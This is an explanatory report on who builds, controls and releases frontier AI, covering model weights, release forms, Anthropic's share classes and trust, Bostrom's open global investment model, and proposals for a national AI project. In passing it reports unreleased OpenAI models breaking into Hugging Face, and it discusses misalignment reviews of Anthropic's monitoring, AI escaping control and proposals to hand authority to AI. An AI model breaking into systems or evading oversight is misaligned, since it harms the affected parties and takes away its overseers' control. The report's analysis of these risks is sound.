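# Who should develop and control advanced AI, and how widely it should be released

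## What it means to develop, control and release an AI system

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should build the most capable AI systems: a private company, a single national project, an international body, or many developers at once. They also disagree about whether a finished system should be released to a few approved users, to the public of one country, or to anyone in the world. Both disagreements centre on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. As of December 2026, a handful of mostly American companies build these models. "Develop", "control" and "release" each cover several different things, and the arguments are hard to follow without separating these meanings.

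### Training, weights and computing power

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process, a developer first gathers and cleans a vast stock of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of simple processing units joined by connections) works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with chosen examples, rewards for outputs the developer wants and penalties for outputs it does not want. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a product. Building a leading system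 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The weights are numbers in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run and alter the model without paying to train it again, so much of the argument about control is about who has the file. A developer without the file can still reproduce some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities even from models whose weights stay secret.

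Computing power, or compute, matters after training too, because every answer uses some, and models that reason at length before answering use more. A few firms own most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap.

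However, leading AI developers don't necessarily own the chips they use. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Plenty of chips therefore exist that a government could use for its own project, but five companies own most of them.

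US companies make the strongest models. The best models with open weights, which anyone may download, are Chinese and some months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short tasks and a model just under seven months older on a simulated attack on a company network. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests don't show the gap in other abilities, and AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap in hacking may be slightly smaller.

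### Six powers inside "control"

Controlling an AI system can mean at least six different things, and one party need not have every kind of control. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 as one underlying model with two names. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strong safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks, and offers Mythos to approved organisations with some of those safeguards lifted.

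1. Paying for training. Anthropic pays, out of its revenue and its investors' money, and it rents its chips mainly from Google and Amazon.
2. Holding the weights. Anthropic holds them, but it also sells the model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google itself manages one version of the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a copy probably sits on machines that Google runs.
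3. Setting the model's rules. Anthropic decides which requests Fable may answer. It passes many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models.
4. Approving release. Anthropic decides when a model is ready, though not always alone. When it launched the earlier Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic undertook to widen access "in consultation with the US government".
5. Choosing users. Security teams and life scientists apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out, and the company vets them.
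6. Switching it off. Anthropic can end anyone's access. So, in effect, can Washington: in June 2026 US export controls, which are legal limits on passing technology to foreigners, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Some of these powers are stronger than others. A government that can stop a model has a veto, but this is much weaker than the power to write the model's rules or direct what its developer builds next. A shareholder helps pay for training but may have no say over who uses the model. Holding the weights comes closest to full control, because a party with its own copy and the chips to run it can rewrite that copy's rules and share it with anyone, and no one else can easily switch it off.

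Outside testers can learn about a system without holding any of the six powers, and a foreign tester may depend on the developer for access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was able to examine Mythos 5 even after a US government review had limited the model's use to selected American organisations. Anthropic then kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release tests.

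A proposal for "government control" or "international control" of AI is therefore vague unless it specifies which powers would change hands. Moving the first two powers to a public body would amount to nationalisation, while moving only the fourth would resemble medicine licensing, with private firms still doing the work.

### Four forms of release

A developer with a finished model can choose among four broad forms of release:

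- Internal use only: the developer's own staff and software run the model, and nobody outside does.
- Vetted access: organisations or people whom the developer or a government has approved use the model through the developer's servers.
- Hosted public access: anyone who accepts the terms, and usually pays, uses the model through servers on which the developer can monitor, limit or end that use.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

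Internal use is an important form of deployment, though it is easy to overlook because outsiders see no change. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Accounts from unnamed employees are weak evidence of how widely a view is held. But there is no doubt that stronger models exist, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

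An unreleased model still poses some risks. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which supports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use is also the form of release that outsiders know least about, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It limits use of the model to those who already own it.

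The four forms are steps on a scale, and a developer can use two of them at once, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its models with hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight release, argues for treating openness in general as a scale, with each further step depending on demonstrated safety and on the risks of the setting.

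### Few users, many countries

The number of users and the number of countries a release reaches vary independently. A release can have few or many users, in one country or several, and real cases fall in at least three of these four combinations.

| | One country | Many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | Claude Mythos 5 just after the 2026 shutdown, when access returned for a set of US organisations | Project Glasswing, with roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries |
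| Many users | Hypothetical: a hosted model open to every resident of one country and to nobody abroad | Claude Fable 5.2 (hosted); GLM-5.2 (open weights) |

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos models to organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme grew from about 50 organisations to 200 in June 2026. That is far fewer than the users of a public chatbot, but the partners work in more countries than most technology treaties would need to get started.

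The lower left cell contains only a hypothetical example, a national project that would serve its own citizens and refuse everyone else. Anthropic's option to process Fable requests only on US machines doesn't belong there, because it restricts where requests are processed but doesn't restrict who can make them.

The table shows the number of users but not who owns each system. Glasswing's foreign partners can use Mythos, but a single American company holds the weights, sets the rules and picks the members. In an international project, many governments could instead share those powers over a model that only a few laboratories use. "International" can therefore describe who benefits from a system or who governs it, and a plan can offer one without the other.

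### What people want from these arrangements

Disputes over these choices are mostly about four values. One is safety, which means preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and harm that a model causes by acting against its developer's wishes. People who prioritise safety tend to favour limiting access to few users and keeping the ability to shut a model down. Safety is also a reason to stagger release. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

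Access concerns who gets the benefits of an AI system, and precautions can limit those benefits for legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that its filters would catch some harmless requests. It sent most questions on biology and chemistry to a weaker model, even when they came from medical researchers without special approval.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people making decisions have a right to make them, through law, consent or election. A company might choose its users wisely and still lack that right. Limits on power are a separate matter, meant to prevent concentration of power, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check. An elected government running the world's only frontier project could start out with full legitimacy and end up with such control. A single guarded project may do well on safety but badly at limiting power.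 Open weights spread power widely, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are released.

### Whether to hand over decisions at all

So far the choice has been about which people hold the six powers. A further question is whether people should keep making the important decisions, and the heads of the leading companies argued about this in public in November 2026.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, had raised it in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to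 reject it. Ball published the lecture on 18 November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in his own name, not OpenAI's.

A week later, companies were quarrelling over the matter. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. The argument relies on an analogy with self-driving cars. If statistics show that the machine kills fewer people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and the same reasoning would apply to any decision that AI demonstrably makes better. Critics answer that each step makes the next one easier, until people have given up governing themselves. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and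 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

Mills compared this with several past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge should be rewarded in people, and that judgement might derive from human values. He also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

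Amodei replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In his view, the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of posturing about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

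Altman and Amodei hold similar views in their on-the-record statements, and Mills attributes the claim that Anthropic's staff lean the other way to unnamed people. Amodei's distinction works well for the car but less well for his 2024 sketch, because deciding who receives what is a large part of what governments do. He offered the sketch as a possibility, though, not a plan.

People could also lose control without agreeing to hand it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, while the systems that run them keep running. A board or a ministry could then hold every power on the list above while understanding little of what it approved. Amodei sees a related danger if models build their successors with too little supervision, because their abilities could then grow faster than people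 can control or adapt to.

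## Companies as developers: ownership, votes and outside oversight

In a company that develops frontier models, managers use most of the six powers day to day, so control depends largely on who can replace them. Shareholders ordinarily elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Founders who need investors' money but want to keep control often hold a class of shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

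Anthropic and OpenAI also have two less common features. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty lets directors forgo profit, but it does little to constrain directors who don't want to, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it. A trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI, each with a public mission, also have the right to choose directors.

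### Anthropic's trust and founders

A company must file a registration statement with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
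| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to the final prospectus as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders' Class F share decides the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues, so the founders and the trust together fill every seat. Other shareholders affect the result only if no majority of the founders agrees how to vote, in which case the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

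Anthropic's seven founders own far less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each and reports that Anthropic's charitable Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their own stake, and the founders' Class F shares let them keep their voting majority after they do.

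According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. This makes the trust independent of both investors and the public. The filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but the four trustees in late October 2026 came from global health, a national security think tank, the Federal Reserve and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would make its board majority less secure than it appears.

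### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. It also took about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company they oversee, the foundation has a large one. Higher profits would pay for more of its charitable work, which gives it a reason to hesitate before sacrificing revenue for safety.

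OpenAI's foundation seems to matter more than Anthropic's public benefit duty, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called the duty "a bigger deal". OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and the foundation's right to dismiss the business's directors is a stronger power than a duty to balance interests.

Even a right of dismissal can fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, but almost all of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Anthropic's trustees would probably face the same problem in an open dispute with the founders, because an AI company loses much of its value if its researchers leave.

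### Open global investment, step by step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that suitably reformed company ownership compares well with the realistic alternatives for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) evaluates his model, open global investment (OGI), against a national project like the Manhattan Project and international bodies modelled on CERN or Intelsat. His reasons are largely practical. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, whereas a purpose-built AGI institution would have to develop its rules under great strain. Companies also already lead the field, so OGI would require less of them than a public takeover would.

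A full version has five parts:

1. Worldwide shareholding. The developer lists its shares, and individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere may buy them. Bostrom would welcome buyers from rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and would like charities that serve all of humanity to own a significant portion.
2. Share classes. Everyone could buy the basic class. Classes with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or to founders.
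3. Stronger internal controls. The company's charter might, for example, require the board to meet more often than usual and give it resources of its own for oversight.
4. Host-government rules. The government where the company is based, in Bostrom's main example the United States, sets safety standards. It can block a product, insist on vetting technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets its standards.
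5. Protection against seizure. The same government commits itself not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign owners to sell.

Government regulation of an AI company conflicts with the government's promises not to seize it, and the conflict grows as AGI approaches. Bostrom expects AI to develop faster than officials can write regulations, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or even placing officials inside the company. But closer involvement makes it easier for the government to take over, so he also looks for ways to deter seizure. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its weights abroad. Above all, politically powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to resist confiscation.

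One of Bostrom's more unusual suggestions is a shared off switch. A group of foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send signed messages to the company's US data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With 12 countries and a minimum of five messages, for instance, eight countries would have to stop sending before the data centres shut down. Bostrom lists this only as a measure to explore, and the US government seems unlikely to accept it for machines it considered vital to national security.

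Bostrom doesn't settle whether there should be one such company or several. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and it limits what any one company can do. If AGI could escape human control, a developer needs enough of a lead over its competitors to stop and test its safeguards. A government that preferred a single company could subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. Today's market is closer to the version with several companies. Bostrom says the status quo already approximates OGI, so his paper is partly a case for leaving the companies in private hands.

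### Would worldwide shareholding be more equal?

A national project may seem fairer than a company because every citizen has a vote, while most people own few shares or none. Bostrom tests this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one person holds everything. The coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under the curve that plots the share of the total held by the poorest fraction of the population, as that fraction rises from 0 to 1.

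Suppose that a US national project gives every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

Area = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from the figure for global wealth, about 0.89, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. By this measure, ownership through the stock market is slightly more equal than ownership by one country's citizens.

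The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The Gini coefficient is high for the national project because 95.8% of people have nothing. Look at the top of the distribution and the ranking reverses. In the national project, the best-placed 1% of humanity would hold 1/4.2 of the total, or about 24%. The richest 1% hold almost half of the world's wealth, by the figure Bostrom himself cites, and presumably at least as much of its shares. Someone who worries about excluding most countries has a reason to prefer OGI, while someone who worries about a small group holding too much could draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. (Bostrom does add that equal stakes for all Americans is an optimistic assumption.)

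The comparison also assumes that people would own an AGI company as widely as they own the world's stocks, but founders, staff and early backers hold most of a real company at first. Bostrom expects taxes on AGI profits to spread the gains further under OGI, but a national project could also share its gains abroad, and the calculation includes neither effect. Finally, the calculation treats a share of the profits as a share of influence, although the share classes Bostrom himself proposes would separate the two.

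### How share classes change the votes

In Bostrom's example, Class A, B and C shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes respectively. He doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be, but a company with 100 shares might have 90 in Class A, nine in Class B and one in Class C.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 90 | 90% | 7.6% |
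| B | 9 | 10 | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

The owner of the Class C share receives 1% of the profits but wins every ordinary vote. The company could issue about 820 more Class A shares, nine times the original number, before that owner lost the majority. Almost all of the company could therefore be widely owned while the same owner kept control.

The vote arithmetic leaves out the most important factor, which is who holds the powerful shares. Fifty governments that had to agree on how to vote a block of Class C shares would exercise control very differently from a single founder with the same votes. The arithmetic also leaves out board seats filled by a separate body, decisions that need more than a simple majority, and the host government's power to overrule everyone. Bostrom gives the vote weights only as an illustration. He would ideally spread votes widely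 as well as profits, but nothing in the mechanism ensures this.

### Objections to OGI

Critics doubt that governments can make the promises OGI depends on. China limits foreign investment and directs its companies closely, and a future US government could break a pledge. Bostrom answers that this affects how likely the model is to come about, not whether it would be desirable. He points to strong demand for US bonds as a sign that investors still trust American commitments. That demand is only partly reassuring, because a government rarely sees its bondholders as a threat to national security. A government can also destroy much of an AI company's value without taking any shares. For example, the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without changing who owned Anthropic.

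Others complain that OGI does too little about misuse or loss of control and doesn't build toward a pause in development. Bostrom replies that governments can add safety rules on top of company ownership, and that a project would go ahead only if both the company and its host government favoured it. He accepts that a pause would suit a different proposal better. The reply is fair, but it leaves safety to rules that the model doesn't specify. It also exposes a conflict within the model, because Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will fight confiscation, and those same people would lose money from a strict safety rule.

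Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, objects to OGI because it would enrich the founders and early investors of AGI companies. He thinks they have made an existential catastrophe more likely, and that the model would legitimise an enormous reward for doing so. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. Its 2026 share sale valued it at more than a thousand times as much.

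Bostrom replies that these people worked within the existing rules, under which financial rewards have little to do with effects on existential risk. He suggests that moral praise and blame may be a better response than retroactive confiscation. OGI would also permit higher taxes on the largest gains, such as an extra 10 percentage points above $1 trillion, though not rates close to 100%. This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about incentives, because anyone deciding today whether to start another risky company can still see how much the last founders made.

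OGI might also last longer than intended. Bostrom means it for the period before superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink governance altogether. But the owners of the most valuable company in history would be well placed to block any reform that took away their position. He hopes that by then it will be easier to see what the situation requires, perhaps with the help of superintelligent advisers.

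### Anthropic's share sale as a test

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, many foreign investors could invest in companies such as Anthropic only indirectly, through listed firms that owned part of them. That changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Anthropic initially offered 980 million Class A shares, roughly 5% of the company, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriting banks then exercised an option to buy more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another 313 million Class N shares, and the two sales totalled about $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

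So the profits are now open to investors worldwide, as OGI recommends, but control is not. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept the October terms, which give the founders 50.1% of the general vote and the trust a board majority. The October filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns Class A holders that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

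Anthropic's Class F share carries no profits, so it separates votes from profits even more completely than the Class C share in the worked example. Class F has 50.1% of the votes and Class C has 85%, but either is enough to win a simple majority vote. The trust makes a larger difference than this gap, because the founders' votes fill only three board seats. Anthropic has no equivalent of Bostrom's special classes for countries that accept a common AI framework. A foreign government that buys Class A shares gets a share of the profits and a vote that normally doesn't affect the outcome.

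The largest outside owners have no general vote either. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all in Class N. They and other suppliers may have more influence through contracts, some of which set the conditions for Anthropic to draw financing or the consequences if it fails to pay rent. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and also competes with it. Zinner cautions that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

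The sale comes closer to Bostrom's model on charitable ownership, given the Public Benefit Fund's 5% and the founders' pledges, although the fund's shares are also Class N. No share sale can provide protection against seizure, because only governments can make that commitment.

Listing had one benefit for people who own no shares, because it required Anthropic to publish its voting structure and describe its risks. Bostrom gives such disclosure as one reason AI companies prefer to stay private, since it may reveal sensitive information to competitors. The same concern limited what outsiders could learn about Anthropic's safety that autumn.

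### What outside reviewers could verify

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026. Two examined parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company had released with redactions in August.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring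 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how, over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The team still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other developers'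 models.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, but the public cannot tell whether it justified each redaction. METR did secure the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

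That access mattered because the public and private reports differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its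 threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR could therefore correct the public's understanding, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its plans. Neither did the people who signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the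 organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

So many signatures show that the view is widely held but don't prove it correct. Anthropic's own filing, however, supports part of the charge. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will otherwise fall behind its rivals. Anthropic also addressed pausing in the filing, three weeks before the statement. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei had called for such a slowdown in September. Bostrom describes the same problem when he compares development by one company with development by several, since a developer that stops to work on safeguards may lose the race to a less careful one.

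## One national project or several competing developers

Several companies now compete to build frontier models. The most discussed alternative in the United States is to merge their work into one national project, usually modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and thought an early start would go better than a panicked late one. He considers security almost enough reason on its own. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the model weights its top priority, a private company probably couldn't stop it, because adequate protection would take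 government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres. He also expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be a military weapon before anything else, and thinks no chief executive should command one. A single authority could also order a delay during the most dangerous stage of development, which competing companies might rush through. And a government could pool the scientists and chips of allied democracies, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

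In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist called the evidence behind this call to race "threadbare". In February 2025 the Trump administration's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark as one sign of how far nuclear analogies have spread.

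Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers electricity as a better comparison. Every tank and missile factory needs it, yet private firms developed it and still supply most of it, with the government as one customer among many. The Manhattan Project also had no bomb industry to absorb, while frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, according to *Soft Nationalization*.

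The security argument survives these objections, but it supports less than Aschenbrenner concludes from it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Other countries also pose a danger. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi national whom OpenAI had identified as a spy. The government therefore has reason to help guard the weights, but it could do this for three companies without merging them.

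### Seizure, shares and contracts

People use "nationalisation" for arrangements that would give the state very different amounts of control. In full nationalisation, the state takes over a company and gains all six powers, from paying for training to switching the system off. With a contract, the company keeps its owners and the state buys influence over what it builds. As a shareholder, the state gets part of any profits and perhaps votes. Reporting duties, safety tests and priority access to models can give officials a good deal of influence without ownership.

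Even advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI mostly envision government contracts with private companies. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner behind the 2024 recommendation, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

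The clearest calls for public ownership in 2026 came from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets Washington direct private industry for national defence. Whether owners are compensated matters, given how much Anthropic alone is worth.

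Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their computing like a public utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated fees. They want open models that serve the public and would give up on AGI as a goal, so their proposal is nearly the opposite of the commission's project. Anthropic's successful share sale three months later made it look unlikely that investors would abandon that company. Public ownership would put the laboratories under whichever administration was in office, and a government that wanted to race could reverse their purpose.

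Partial government ownership drew interest from both left and right. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms' stock, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, use their votes and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. Days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before either man spoke. Altman had also suggested publicly that it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He stands to benefit from a government stake because OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and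 a government would find it hard to let a company it partly owns fail. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and state power and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system.

Owning a large stake in a company does not always bring control. A public fund with half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would still lose a general vote to the founders' special share, so the board seats in Sanders's bill would matter more than the size of the fund's stake.

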